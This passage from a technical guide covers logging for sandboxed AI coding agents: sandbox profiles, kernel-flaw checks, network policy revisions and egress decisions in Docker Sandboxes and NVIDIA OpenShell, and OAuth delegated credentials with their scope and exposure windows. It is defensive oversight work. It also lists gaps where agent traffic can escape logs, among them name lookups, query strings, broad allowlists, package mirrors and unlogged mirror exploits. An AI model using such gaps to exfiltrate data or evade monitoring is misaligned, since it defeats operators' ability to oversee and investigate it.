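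A useful exception record contains the tool call's identifier, the hash of the profile the call left, whatever isolation applied instead, who or what approved the exception, and when the approval expired. The expiry matters because Codex users can approve an action once or for the whole session. The approval source should be specific. In interactive terminal sessions, Claude Code logs "config" as the source whether an automatic approval came from a personal rule, a company policy or an approval earlier in the session, so the event does not show which one applied.

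The profile can also change during a session, which would make a profile logged only at the start out of date. If someone edits Claude Code's lists of permitted folders, the next sandboxed command runs under the new lists. OpenAI documents a command that lets Codex users switch permission modes during a session.

Inspect's logs have a good format for such changes. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each update during a run contains the new value, the previous value if known, the time, the author, an optional reason, and whether the change affected one task or every task in the process. Applying the updates in order to the starting values gives the configuration at any point. Inspect uses this format for evaluation settings such as time limits, but it would also work for sandbox profiles.

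Each restart needs a new profile, even if the session keeps its identifier, as a resumed Claude Code session normally does. Someone may have installed a missing sandbox component in the meantime, or a container may have started from a newer image with the same tag. A run with planned phases can also need more than one profile. A run in Codex's cloud version needs two because it has network access and secrets during setup, but Codex removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts.

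Child agents don't always inherit their parent's restrictions. Claude Code's subagents share the parent's process and sandbox settings, but its background sessions run in separate processes, and their own settings determine whether they have a sandbox. If each child's log entry contains its own profile hash and the parent's identifier, an investigator can find the parent's entry and check whether the hashes match. Hooks and local tool servers need entries too, because they run with the user's full access even when the agent that triggered them is in a sandbox.

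### What current tools log

The table compares the documented logs of Codex, Claude Code, Inspect and Ellipsis, a hosted service that runs agents in its own sandboxes.

| Part of the profile | Codex | Claude Code | Inspect | Ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox mode | Requests to leave the sandbox | Sandbox type and optional configuration file | Sandbox identifier |
| Software version | Codex version | Claude Code version | Package versions | Not listed |
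| Operating system | Not listed | Version | Not listed | Not listed |
| Image digest | Not listed | Not listed | Only if the configuration file specifies it | Not listed |
| User privileges | Not listed | Not listed | Command options, which may include the account | Not listed |
| System-call filter | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Devices and control sockets | Not listed | Some managed settings | Only through the configuration file | Not listed |
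| Configuration version | Not listed | Optional hash of managed settings | Code commit and a flag for uncommitted changes | Optional name and commit |

None of the four describes a separate field for the image digest, the system-call filter or attached control sockets. OpenAI calls its list of Codex events representative, so Codex may log more than the list shows.

OpenAI's documentation is also unclear about how often Codex logs the sandbox mode. One page includes it in the general information attached to events, while another lists it only for the event that opens a conversation. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* that Codex emits this event once per session. An operator can check how often the mode is logged by switching modes in a test session and looking at the exported events.

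Claude Code logs changes to the permission mode and to managed settings, which helps with recording exceptions. The permission mode determines when the agent must ask before acting and is separate from the sandbox, so a change of mode does not show whether a sandbox was running. The operating-system version is useful for checking for flaws later, but on Linux an operator should confirm that it identifies the exact kernel build.

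Sandboxes that Inspect logs as the same type can differ greatly. If an evaluation provides no configuration, Inspect creates a Docker container without network access. A custom configuration replaces the default completely, and if it omits the network setting, Docker allows outbound internet access. Inspect logs the type as "docker" in both cases. An investigator would need the configuration file, which should be traceable from the logged commit unless someone ran the evaluation with uncommitted changes. Inspect also logs individual actions in the sandbox, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists fields for the command, the files read or written and the first part of any long output. These entries show what the agent did through the sandbox, but the tools' own code runs outside it.

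With a hosted service, fields missing from the log may exist only in the provider's records. Ellipsis' *Session events* defines an entry for scheduling a session, with fields for a sandbox identifier and the name and commit of the configuration. It permits other fields but defines none for the isolation type or kernel. A customer investigating an incident would have to send the provider the sandbox identifier and hope that matching records still exist. It is better to ask what the provider keeps, and for how long, before running anything sensitive.

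Operators who run their own containers can fill most of these gaps without waiting for the agent's developers. Docker can report a running container's image, user, privileges, devices and mounted folders, and a small program on the host can store these with the kernel version. The agent doesn't need access to this program, but the record still needs protection, for reasons explained in later sections.

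### Checking the kernel after the run

A correct profile can still overstate the isolation. It lists the restrictions that the kernel was supposed to enforce, but a flaw in the kernel may let code bypass them, and that flaw may be unknown at the time of the run.

Investigators can use the logged kernel version to check past runs against flaws discovered later. Suppose researchers publish a kernel flaw that lets code escape from a container. The investigator looks up the affected builds and searches the profiles for runs that used them. If the other fields show that the filter blocked a system call the exploit requires, or that a device it requires was not attached, the investigator can usually rule out that run. In each remaining run, the agent may have been able to reach the host, along with any files, credentials and other containers on it.

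The search only works if the log contains the right kernel version. Linux distributions often add security fixes to an older kernel without changing its main version number, so the log needs the distribution's full build number, not just "6.8". It has to be the build that was running, because an installed update usually takes effect only after a restart. Some systems can patch a running kernel, and those patches need a separate entry. If the harness runs on a laptop and the container on a remote server, the log needs the server's kernel version.

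The same search works for other parts of the sandbox. In its documentation, UK AISI tells Inspect users to keep Docker, the container runtime and the host's operating system updated, because Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs but does not check for security updates. The host may therefore be unpatched even if the log records that Inspect's checks passed.

A match shows that an escape was possible, so investigators still need logs from the host to find out whether one happened. If no run matches, there may still be undiscovered flaws, so the operator should repeat the search when researchers publish a new one.

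## Recording network rules and each outbound connection

An agent's code may be able to send data out of its sandbox even if it cannot get out itself, so an investigator needs the network rules as well as the sandbox profile. A policy revision is one numbered or hashed version of those rules, recorded with the times it was in force. It shows which connections were possible. An egress decision is a decision to allow or refuse one outbound connection, recorded with the rule that decided it. A log of these decisions shows which connections the agent's code tried to make.

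### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent runs an install command, and the package manager needs a file from files.pythonhosted.org, a site that serves Python packages.

The package manager first asks a resolver, a server that looks up names, to turn the name into a numerical address. The resolver can log the name, the answer and the machine that asked. The format for Linux security events from Datadog, a monitoring company, also has a field for the size of the lookup request. A lookup doesn't show that a connection followed. If the sandbox uses a web proxy, the package manager may instead send the name to the proxy, which looks it up.

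The request next reaches a firewall or a proxy. A basic firewall's log is hard to interpret because it contains addresses and port numbers but no hostnames, and many websites can share one address. A proxy receives the hostname and port. If it can also inspect the sandbox's processes, it can log which program made the request, as OpenShell does.

The proxy then compares the request with its rules. According to Docker's *Organization policies*, Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolation, blocks a request if any deny rule matches it, even when allow rules also match, or if no rule allows it. OpenShell requires the destination and the calling program to match the same policy entry. The log should include the matching rule or a note that none matched.

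The decision may be to allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person's approval. A request to a permitted hostname can still fail because of the address the name resolves to. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that after a rule allows the hostname, OpenShell looks up its address and rejects any internal address the policy does not declare. Without this check, whoever controls a permitted hostname could point it at a company's internal database.

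Finally, the proxy tries to connect to the outside server, which may be switched off or refuse the connection. The proxy can't log whether the connection succeeded until this stage, or how much data went in each direction until the connection closes.

Most web traffic is encrypted. If the proxy doesn't decrypt it, it can log the destination's name and port, the times and the amount of data, but not which page the program requested, whether it was fetching or uploading, or what it sent. By default, OpenShell decrypts web traffic using a temporary certificate authority that the sandbox's programs trust, so it can also log the web address and the method, such as GET for fetching or POST for sending. Operators can turn decryption off for a destination, for instance because the server requires the client's own certificate, and the log then shows only the connection.

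Docker logs the method and path if the policy requires a check of each web request. Its records leave out agent output and parameter values. This keeps many secrets out of the log, but an investigator can't tell from it what data left the sandbox.

### The rules in force

A record of a policy revision should contain the complete rules, their hash, the sandboxes they applied to, and when they loaded and stopped applying. As with sandbox profiles, recording only the name is not enough, because the rules under that name can change. Docker offers presets called Open, Balanced and Locked Down, and Docker's *Local policy* notes that since version 0.35.0 Balanced has also allowed every domain name ending in blob.core.windows.net, where customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud store files. Two sandboxes logged as "Balanced" can therefore have had access to quite different parts of the network.

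Network defaults can differ even more. In March 2026, new Docker sandboxes allowed all traffic by default except to certain blocked address ranges. Docker now asks users of local sandboxes to choose a preset, but its hosted platform applies the Open policy by default. Moving an agent from a laptop to the hosted service can therefore give it more network access without anyone editing a rule.

Rules also come from several sources, and it can be hard to tell how they combine. *Organization policies* lists a developer's own deny rules as still active under an organisation's policy, but Docker's *Monitoring policies* describes local rules as having no effect in that situation. For sandboxes in Docker's cloud, *Manage cloud network policy* warns that the displayed policy is not the full combination of applicable rules. OpenShell can display both the policy a user wrote and the one the sandbox enforces.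 The enforced version, which includes entries added by connected services, is the one to save.

The load time matters because a change does not take effect immediately. Docker's policy changes can take up to five minutes to reach a developer's machine, and an agent can do a lot in that time. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, OpenShell logs one event with the old and new revision numbers when it detects a change, and another with the policy's hash when the new rules have loaded.

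Some policy revisions never take effect. OpenShell enforces its rules through a supervisor, a component that runs separately from the agent. If a new policy fails validation in the supervisor, OpenShell by default refuses all new connections until a valid policy arrives. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* also describes a setting that keeps the previous rules active, for operators who care more about availability. In both cases the newest policy is not in force, so an investigator cannot use it to determine which rules applied. OpenShell's events identify the rejected policy and record whether the previous one is still active.

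A connection can also outlast the rule that allowed it. OpenShell prevents this by closing existing connections when the rules change, so each connection falls under one revision of the rules. If a proxy leaves connections open, the investigator needs to know when each one closed as well as the revision under which it opened.

An agent can prompt a change to the network rules. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature that lets an agent propose a new rule after a refusal. If a developer approves the rule, it loads into the running sandbox. Docker can also hold a request for approval, and the approval then covers later requests from that sandbox. An agent may therefore finish a run with more access than it had at the start. The new revision of the rules should include the refused request that led to the change and the name of the person who approved it.

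### Why a log of refusals cannot establish reach

Logging only refusals saves space, because most connections in a working setup are permitted, but it can produce the same empty log for three very different runs. In the first, the sandbox had no network access and the agent never tried to connect. In the second, every destination was open but the agent made no connections. In the third, every destination was open and the agent sent files to forty of them.

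A log of allowed connections would identify a run that used the network. Only the policy revision would distinguish a run with no network access from one with an open connection it never used. This difference matters if the log may have lost entries, because the agent in the first case could not have sent anything, while the agent in the second could have.

Refusals are still worth recording, since they show what an agent's code attempted and provide some evidence that the proxy was working. OpenShell sends an error message to the refused program, and NVIDIA considers part of that message suitable for an agent's transcript. However, a program started by a tool call can ignore the error and print nothing, so the proxy's log is more dependable than the agent's output. Docker (2026) overstates this difference by arguing that refused and held requests leave no trace in the agent's output, so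 that only the component that enforces the rules can see them.

A proxy may log "deny" for a request that it let through. Docker has an audit mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Docker's sample record of a refusal contains this mode, yet the caption describes the request as blocked. A local rule may have blocked the request while the mode described only the organisation's policy, but the record doesn't show whether this happened. OpenShell's rules for individual web requests also start in an audit mode, which logs violations but still forwards the traffic. A decision record should therefore state separately what the rule required and what the proxy did.

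### What a decision record should contain

An invented record of the package download could look like this, with a shortened hash and added line breaks:

```
{"opened":"14:07:56.204","closed":"14:07:58.911","run":318,
 "program":"/usr/bin/pip","process":2187,
 "name":"files.pythonhosted.org",
 "address":"203.0.113.24","port":443,
 "revision":"c52e...90ab","rule":"python_packages",
 "decision":"allow","enforced":true,"result":"connected",
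 "bytes_sent":1840,"bytes_received":5310224}
```

The run's identifier lets an investigator distinguish this connection from those of other agents using the same proxy. Both the name and the address are necessary because a name can resolve to different addresses over time. The rule is recorded with the revision because somebody may later change what "python_packages" allows.

The program's name is useful but can mislead. An entry for pip narrows down what happened, but an entry for Python covers any script that Python can run. OpenShell can also permit a connection because one of the program's parent processes is authorised. OpenShell hashes each authorised program when it first sees it and refuses connections if the file later changes, so an agent can't simply replace a permitted program with another.

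The number of bytes sent helps distinguish a download from a large upload. In the example, 1,840 bytes is a plausible size for a request and far too small for a customer database. But a cloud key would easily fit, so a low count can't show that a key stayed private.

The proxy can log the total byte counts only after the connection closes. It should write one entry when the connection opens and another when it closes, because otherwise a crash could leave no record of a connection that was still open.

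### The Docker and OpenShell formats

The table compares the two products' documented records of network decisions.

| Part of the record | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Run | Sandbox identifier and an identifier for each run of Docker's background service | Separate log for each sandbox |
| Calling program | Not listed; the agent's name if Docker knows it | Path and process number |
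| Destination | Host and port | Name and port; the address in some refusals |
| Matching rule | Yes, or a note that none matched | Yes, or a reason for the refusal |
| Policy revision | Policy identifier without a revision number | Separate events when the policy changes |
| Result | Decision and enforcement mode, with a separate event type for outcomes | Allowed or denied |
| Bytes sent | Not listed | Only for some inspected messages on WebSocket connections, which stay open for two-way traffic |
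| When it is on | For licensed users under an enforced organisation policy | Always for one-line entries; full records and export are optional |
| Where it goes | The developer's machine, Docker's cloud or both | The gateway's memory and the supervisor's log files |

Neither product's sample decision record includes the policy revision, so an investigator has to match decisions to revisions by time. This is easier in OpenShell, whose log also contains the policy changes. Docker logs policy synchronisations, but its documentation doesn't list a revision number or hash for those events. An organisation that uses Docker should save its own dated copies of the rules.

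Several agent runs can share the same Docker sandbox and session identifiers, because the sandbox identifier stays the same after a restart and the session identifier refers to the background service. An investigator then has to use the times to tell the runs apart.

Docker's *Audit logs* explains that users without a licence, or without an enforced organisation policy, generate no audit records. They can still view a live traffic log, which shows the number of connections to each destination and the time of the last one. In Docker's example, 42 requests to Anthropic's API appear as one line with one time, so an investigator could not tell which of them came before a suspicious tool call. The audit records also don't cover sandboxes in Docker's cloud, which have a separate decision log.

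Docker never deletes the audit files on a developer's machine, and it keeps the copies in its cloud for 90 days. The log format has changed quickly. A May 2026 sample in Docker's *Audit logging* lacks the sandbox identifier, policy identifier and matching rule name that appear in the October sample. Each record includes the format version, which investigators need to compare logs from different months.

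OpenShell's one-line entries are always on, according to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, but they can disappear quickly. NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* states that the gateway keeps up to 2,000 recent lines per sandbox in memory. OpenShell can write one line for an allowed connection and another for the web request inside it, so an install that downloads 200 packages over separate connections could add 400 lines, and five such installs would fill the buffer. The gateway loses the lines when it restarts or when somebody deletes the sandbox.

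The supervisor's own files don't last much longer. OpenShell starts a new file each day and keeps the latest three. Under Docker or Podman (a similar container system), the files are lost when the supervisor's container stops. OpenShell can also drop entries under heavy load, and NVIDIA does not guarantee a complete history from either source.

This is more cautious than the claim in NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* (March 2026) that "no connection bypasses logging". An operator who wants evidence after an incident should send the full records to separate storage from the start and check them for missing entries.

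### Connections that the records miss or misrepresent

**Broad allowlist entries.** An allowlist rule for one name can give the agent access to thousands of strangers' accounts. Any Azure customer can create storage under blob.core.windows.net, so the wildcard for that domain in Docker's Balanced preset includes accounts unrelated to the user's company. The decision record should contain the exact name, which identifies the account. The name is less informative for GitHub, because everyone's projects share github.com. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com gives access to any content there, including other users' uploads. Only the path of a web request shows which project the agent visited, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read the path. Some products limit how broad a rule can be. For example, OpenShell rejects wildcards such as "*.com", according to NVIDIA's *Policy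 Schema Reference*.

**Permitted services that can carry data out.** NVIDIA treats every permitted destination as a possible way for data to leave, and Anthropic learned the same from file uploads through its own API. Read-only rules reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a request to fetch a page can itself contain data. Docker's log omits the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. This protects secrets that legitimate programs put there but also hides any data an agent sent out that way. Byte counts would hint at such a transfer, but Docker's format doesn't list them.

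**Name lookups.** A resolver forwards queries it can't answer to outside servers, and whoever runs a domain's server can see the names looked up in it. A lookup can therefore carry a small amount of data out of a sandbox even if no connection follows, and the proxy's log would not show it. For connections that use its own name lookup, OpenShell resolves only names that the policy permits. A wildcard permits every matching name, so exact names are safer. OpenShell records failed lookups of permitted names, but NVIDIA points out that logging them does not close the channel. If all traffic goes through a web proxy that does the lookups, the sandbox may not need a resolver.

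A proxy can only log the traffic it receives. Programs often learn about the proxy from an environment variable, which they can ignore, so something else has to block every other route. OpenShell's Docker and Podman containers have no network of their own, and its virtual machines have no network device. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, the block depends on a network plug-in that the operator supplies. NVIDIA advises operators to verify that the plug-in enforces the rules.

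Some products also have built-in routes with different rules. A program in a Docker sandbox can ask the host's browser to open a page. Docker checks the policy first and logs the request, but the browser runs outside the sandbox, so anything the page loads afterwards would not pass through the sandbox's proxy. OpenShell can forward an agent's own monitoring data to an outside collector without any network rule for it. This feature is off by default, and the record of the rules should note whether it is on.

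### Following a request through a package mirror

A package mirror or cache makes its own connections to the internet, as OpenAI's package service did. The sandbox's proxy logs only the agent's connection to the mirror. A firewall may log the mirror's request to the internet, but without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match the two log entries by time. That is unreliable if hundreds of agents use the same mirror.

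The mirror can narrow this gap by logging each of its outbound requests under the identifier of the run that caused it. It needs to get the identifier from a source that the agent can't change. The proxy in front of the mirror can add the identifier to each request and overwrite any value that the agent supplied. Alternatively, each run can have its own credential for the mirror. An invented log could look like this:

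```
proxy   14:07:56  run 318  allow    pip -> mirror.internal:443
mirror  14:07:56  run 318  request  chartlib 2.4.1, not in cache
mirror  14:07:57  run 318  fetch    registry.example:443, sent 612 bytes
proxy   14:31:07  run 318  allow    python3 -> mirror.internal:443
mirror  14:31:07  run 318  fetch    198.51.100.7:443, sent 48210 bytes
```

The first three lines describe an ordinary install. The last line shows the mirror sending 48 kilobytes to an address that is not a package registry. Someone searching for run 318 would find this transfer immediately, but with the proxy's log alone they would see two permitted connections to the mirror.

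OpenShell already labels monitoring data this way. Its supervisor adds the sandbox's identifier to the data it forwards from an agent. NVIDIA doesn't describe doing the same for package mirrors, but an operator could add similar labels in any service that makes requests on agents' behalf.

If run 290 caused the mirror to fetch and cache a harmful package, run 318 may later receive the cached copy without a new outbound request. The mirror should log the file's hash and the run that first fetched it, so investigators can find every run that received it. Mirrors also refresh files on a schedule, and those requests should have an explicit "no run" entry, because assigning them to the last active agent would create false leads.

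The mirror's log is only reliable while the mirror works as intended. An agent that exploits a flaw in the mirror may be able to make requests that the mirror doesn't log or logs under the wrong run. A separate firewall should therefore record the mirror's outbound connections too. The firewall's log won't show which run was responsible, but a connection that appears there and not in the mirror's log is a reason to investigate.

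### Testing the boundary at start-up

Before the agent starts, a small program in its sandbox can try connections that the rules forbid and log the results. *Manage cloud network policy* recommends a manual version of this test, in which the user tries a connection from inside the sandbox and reads the decision log. Docker also has a command that reports whether the policy would allow a given destination, but it only evaluates the rules, so it can't detect a route that avoids the proxy.

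The best target for the test is a server that the operator runs outside the network, because the operator can confirm that it was on and check whether the connection arrived. A test against a server that is down will pass even if the network is open. The program should also try a permitted destination. If that fails too, the network may be broken, and the refusals are weak evidence that the rules work.

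The results could appear in the log like this, a few seconds before the agent's first action:

```
14:02:06  run 318  policy c52e...90ab loaded
14:02:07  run 318  test  permitted name, through proxy   connected
14:02:07  run 318  test  forbidden name, through proxy   refused
14:02:08  run 318  test  forbidden address, direct       no route
14:02:08  run 318  test  lookup of forbidden name        no answer
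```

The direct attempt is the most informative of these because it shows whether a program can bypass the proxy. If any forbidden attempt succeeds, the harness should not start the agent. Running a test like this on every machine in the exercise would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations on the first run.

A passed test proves only that the test program could not reach that server, from that machine and by the routes it tried, at that moment. A forgotten wildcard could still permit thousands of other destinations. In OpenShell, the result also depends on the calling program, so a test with one command-line tool shows little about what Python can reach. The test program should connect through the same programs that the agent will use.

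Indirect routes need a separate test. The program can request a harmless package that the package mirror has not stored. If the package arrives, the mirror can fetch from outside, and the log should list this as a known indirect route. Tests like this would not have found the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

The rules can change soon after the test, so the operator should repeat the test after every restart and policy revision and log the revision's hash with the result.

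## Recording delegated credentials, their scope and their lifetime

An agent that can reach a company's ticket system over the network normally still needs a credential to read or change a ticket. A delegated credential is a key or token that lets the agent act for a person or another system. Anyone who copies it may be able to use it from another machine, even after the operator has deleted the sandbox, so investigators need to know how long each credential worked as well as what it permitted.

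### How an agent gets its credentials

An agent running on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's login. The command-line tools are already signed in, so no log entry shows when the agent gained access, and other services record its requests under the developer's name.

An agent that runs unattended usually has a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account may have wider rights than the people who give the agent tasks. An employee who can't open the salary files might then read them by asking the agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a separation of roles, in which the person who makes a request, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may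 all be different. The record for a service account should therefore include the person whose request started the task, even if the account isn't connected to that person.

An operator can also have a server issue a short-lived token for each task. These tokens are the easiest credentials to record, because the server can log each token when issuing it.

The agent's code may find keys that nobody meant to give it, in files or in environment variables (settings a program inherits from whatever started it). On many cloud machines, any program can also request credentials from a local address. Before the agent starts, a small program can check the usual places inside the sandbox and log the names of any files and variables that hold keys, but not their contents. It will miss keys in unusual places, so an empty result is only weak evidence that the agent has no access to unintended keys.

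The record should also show whether the agent's code could read the secret or only use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, because someone could manipulate the model into revealing them. A harness can follow this rule and still leave the secret in a file that the agent's commands can open. In a safer design, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the secret and adds it to permitted requests, so the code can use the secret during the run but can't copy it.

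### How token exchange works

Many online services accept tokens issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access. An authorization server issues an access token, the software presents it to a service, and the service decides whether to carry out the request. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, defines how to exchange one token for another. Suppose an employee named Dana asks a reporting agent to summarise complaints from a ticket system.

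1. Dana signs in, and the harness receives a token that represents her.
2. The harness sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that proves the agent's own identity. It also states which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who is allowed to.
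4. The server issues a new token for the ticket system, possibly with fewer permissions than the harness requested.
5. The harness sends the new token with each request. The ticket system checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, and then applies its own rules.

The contents of the new token could look like this invented example. (Real tokens store times as a number of seconds since 1970.)

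```
{"jti":"tk-7c19","iss":"login.example",
 "sub":"dana","act":{"sub":"report-agent-412"},
 "aud":"tickets.example","scope":"tickets.read",
 "iat":"09:14:00","exp":"10:14:00"}
```

The `sub` field identifies Dana, and `act` identifies the reporting agent, which is acting for her. If the reporting agent passes part of the job to a helper agent, the helper can exchange this token for a new one. In the new token, `act` identifies the helper, and a second `act` nested inside it identifies the reporting agent. Each further exchange can add another link to the delegation chain. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider the current actor but not earlier ones. An investigator can use the earlier entries to see how the helper came to act for Dana.

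Token exchange can produce tokens that don't identify the agent. The actor token is optional, and RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token represents only Dana. The tokens the server issues are therefore worth checking.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement for ordinary access tokens, in which the `client_id` field identifies the agent and `sub` identifies the person. This works for a single agent, but one `client_id` can't record a chain of agents.

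### When an agent reuses the person's token

If the harness skips the exchange and sends Dana's own token to the ticket system, the request may still work, but the ticket system's log will attribute everything to Dana. An investigator can't separate the agent's 300 requests from the dozen that Dana made that morning, and the ticket system can't apply stricter rules to agents. Dana's token may also permit far more than the task requires. Responders may hesitate to revoke it because that could interrupt Dana's own work.

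At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described helper agents that use the credentials of the orchestrator, the agent that started them. Every request they send to a service appears to come from the orchestrator. Another participant suggested that OAuth already has ways to prevent this kind of sharing. For example, an authorization server can tie a token to a private key, so that a helper agent can't use a copy of the token unless it can also read the key.

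Tools can also pass an agent's token on to the services behind them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because it makes the token easier to steal, and suggest that the tool exchange it for a new one.

### What to log for each credential

| Field | Usual source | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-secret identifier | `jti`, or a hash of the token | Find the credential in other logs |
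| Issuer | `iss` | Request the issue records, or revocation |
| Holder | `act` or `client_id` | Identify the agent and, ideally, the run |
| Person represented | `sub` | Look up that person's rights at the time |
| Scope | `scope` | Rule out actions that the credential did not permit |
| Audience | `aud` | List the services that should accept the credential |
| Issue time | `iat` | Find the start of the exposure |
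| Expiry | `exp` | Find the latest time when the credential could work |
| Renewal | The issuer's log | Connect each replacement to the original |
| Revocation | The issuer's log and the services' logs | Find out whether the exposure ended early, and why |

The scope field should record the permissions the server granted, which may differ from those the harness requested. If a key has no expiry date, the expiry field should contain "none", because a blank field could also mean that nobody checked.

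Some tokens are random strings with no readable fields, so a service has to ask the authorization server what they permit. The log's record of their scope and lifetime has to come from that server too.

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) draft sets a lower minimum. It requires audit events to record the agent, the person or system it represents, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, a correlation identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any revocation with its cause. It does not require the token's scope, expiry or identifier. An investigator with only the required fields would know that the reporting agent read a ticket for Dana, but not whether the same token could have been used to delete the ticket.

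The log must never contain the secret itself. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, and far more people and systems usually have access to a log than to the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker could find an access token in a log file or crash dump and use it for a new transaction. They recommend logging token identifiers or hashes instead.

It's easy to break this rule by accident, for example by storing a whole token like Dana's to keep its readable fields. The logging software should copy out the fields and discard the signature, because a service that checks signatures will reject a token without one. A hash is safe for a long random token but not for a short password, which needs a randomly chosen identifier instead. A command may also print a key into the transcript. If the harness replaces the key with its identifier before storing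 the output, the investigator can still see that the key reached the model.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and business applications that combines several of these measures. The gateway stores agents' keys only as hashes and includes key identifiers in its audit events. Its logs must not contain bearer tokens.

### Calculating the effective permission

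A token's scope is only an upper limit on what the agent could do with it. The represented person may have fewer rights than the token covers, and the receiving service may have rules of its own. A request should succeed only if all three allow it:

effective permission = token's scope ∩ represented party's rights ∩ service's rules

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the sets. If the agent acts through a service account rather than for a person, the middle set is the account's rights.

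Suppose Dana's agent has a token whose scope is broader than the one above and covers reading and editing tickets in every department. But the ticket system does not let agents edit anything.

| Request | Token's scope | Dana's rights | Service's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sales ticket | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| Edit a sales ticket | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refused |
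| Read a personnel ticket | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refused |
| Delete a sales ticket | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refused |

If the agent had used Dana's own token instead, the ticket system could not have recognised it as an agent, and the edit would have succeeded.

The calculation has to compare each operation together with its resource. Suppose a token allows reading sales tickets and editing support tickets, while the person may edit sales tickets and read support tickets. If the system treats reading and editing as separate rights, every request fails, because the two lists have no permission in common even though they contain the same operations and departments.

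All three parts have to describe the time of the call. The scope is in the credential record, but the person's rights may have changed since the call, and the history of those rights is usually in the company's directory or in the service itself. An investigator who can't recover the rights can use the scope as a cautious estimate of what the agent could do. If the scope is missing instead, the estimate has to include everything the person could do on the service.

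An OpenPort gateway shows an agent only the tools that its current scopes and the gateway's policy allow, and this list is a useful record of part of this overlap. If the operator saves the list at the start of a run and after each change, investigators don't have to reconstruct it from old settings. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the list has no separate term for a person's rights, because the keys belong to applications.

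Flaws can make the real permission wider than this calculation suggests. If a credential can create other credentials, each new one needs its own record with a link to the original, because it may have a different scope and a later expiry.

### Calculating how long a credential was exposed

A credential's exposure lasts from its issue until it expires or its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. Revocation takes effect when a service stops accepting the credential, which can be later than when somebody revokes it.

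Dana's agent received its token at 09:14, and the token expires at 10:14. The operator deletes the sandbox at 09:24, becomes suspicious and revokes the token at 09:44. The exposure depends on how each service checks tokens:

| How the service checks the token | Last possible use | Exposure | Part after the sandbox had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the authorization server about every request | 09:44 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
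| Remembers the server's answer for ten minutes | 09:54 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checks only the signature and expiry time | 10:14 | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

Revocation did not affect the last service. Some services also accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case their clocks differ from the issuer's.

These gaps are common because most agents don't run for long. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article about the IETF draft, notes that most agent instances last only seconds or minutes. If a two-minute run uses a one-hour token, the token remains exposed for 58 minutes after the run ends. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly because they can replace explicit revocation. With a five-minute token, a service that ignores revocation would leave a gap of at most a few minutes.

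An OAuth refresh token can undo this advantage because it lets software obtain new access tokens without the person signing in again. If the agent's code could read the refresh token, the exposure lasts until that token stops working. A record of only the access token's expiry would make the exposure look much shorter than it was.

If a key existed before the run, the relevant exposure starts when the agent's code could first read the key and ends when the key stops working. If the code could use the key only through a proxy, the exposure normally ends when the operator cuts off that access.

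Requests refused after revocation are also worth logging. Zhu and colleagues require revocation to take effect immediately on every part of the gateway, and each resulting refusal to produce an audit entry with a standard reason. If such an entry appears after the sandbox is gone, another program or person probably still has a copy of the key.

### Joining the agent's records to a service's audit log

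The agent's own records can't reveal what somebody did with a copied token, but the receiving service's audit log may. To connect the two, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both. Invented entries for Dana's agent could look like this:

```
issuer   09:14:00  run 412  issue   tk-7c19, report agent for dana
harness  09:15:20  run 412  call 6  tk-7c19, search tickets
service  09:15:21  tk-7c19  read 40 tickets
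host     09:24:00  run 412  sandbox deleted
service  09:41:55  tk-7c19  read 9200 tickets
```

The first read matches call 6. The second came almost 18 minutes after the operator deleted the sandbox, so something outside the sandbox used the token. The transcript would not show that use.

GitHub documents a way to make this connection. Its audit log for large organisations has a `hashed_token` field, which contains a SHA-256 hash of the token used for an event. If the operator stores the same hash when the agent receives its token, an investigator can search the audit log for it. GitHub encodes the hash in base64, while many tools print hashes in hexadecimal, so the investigator may have to convert it first. A search with the wrong encoding returns nothing, which could look like evidence that nobody used the token.

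An event that matches no tool call needs further checking, because it could come from code that the agent started or from somebody else who had the token. The time and network address can help distinguish these cases.

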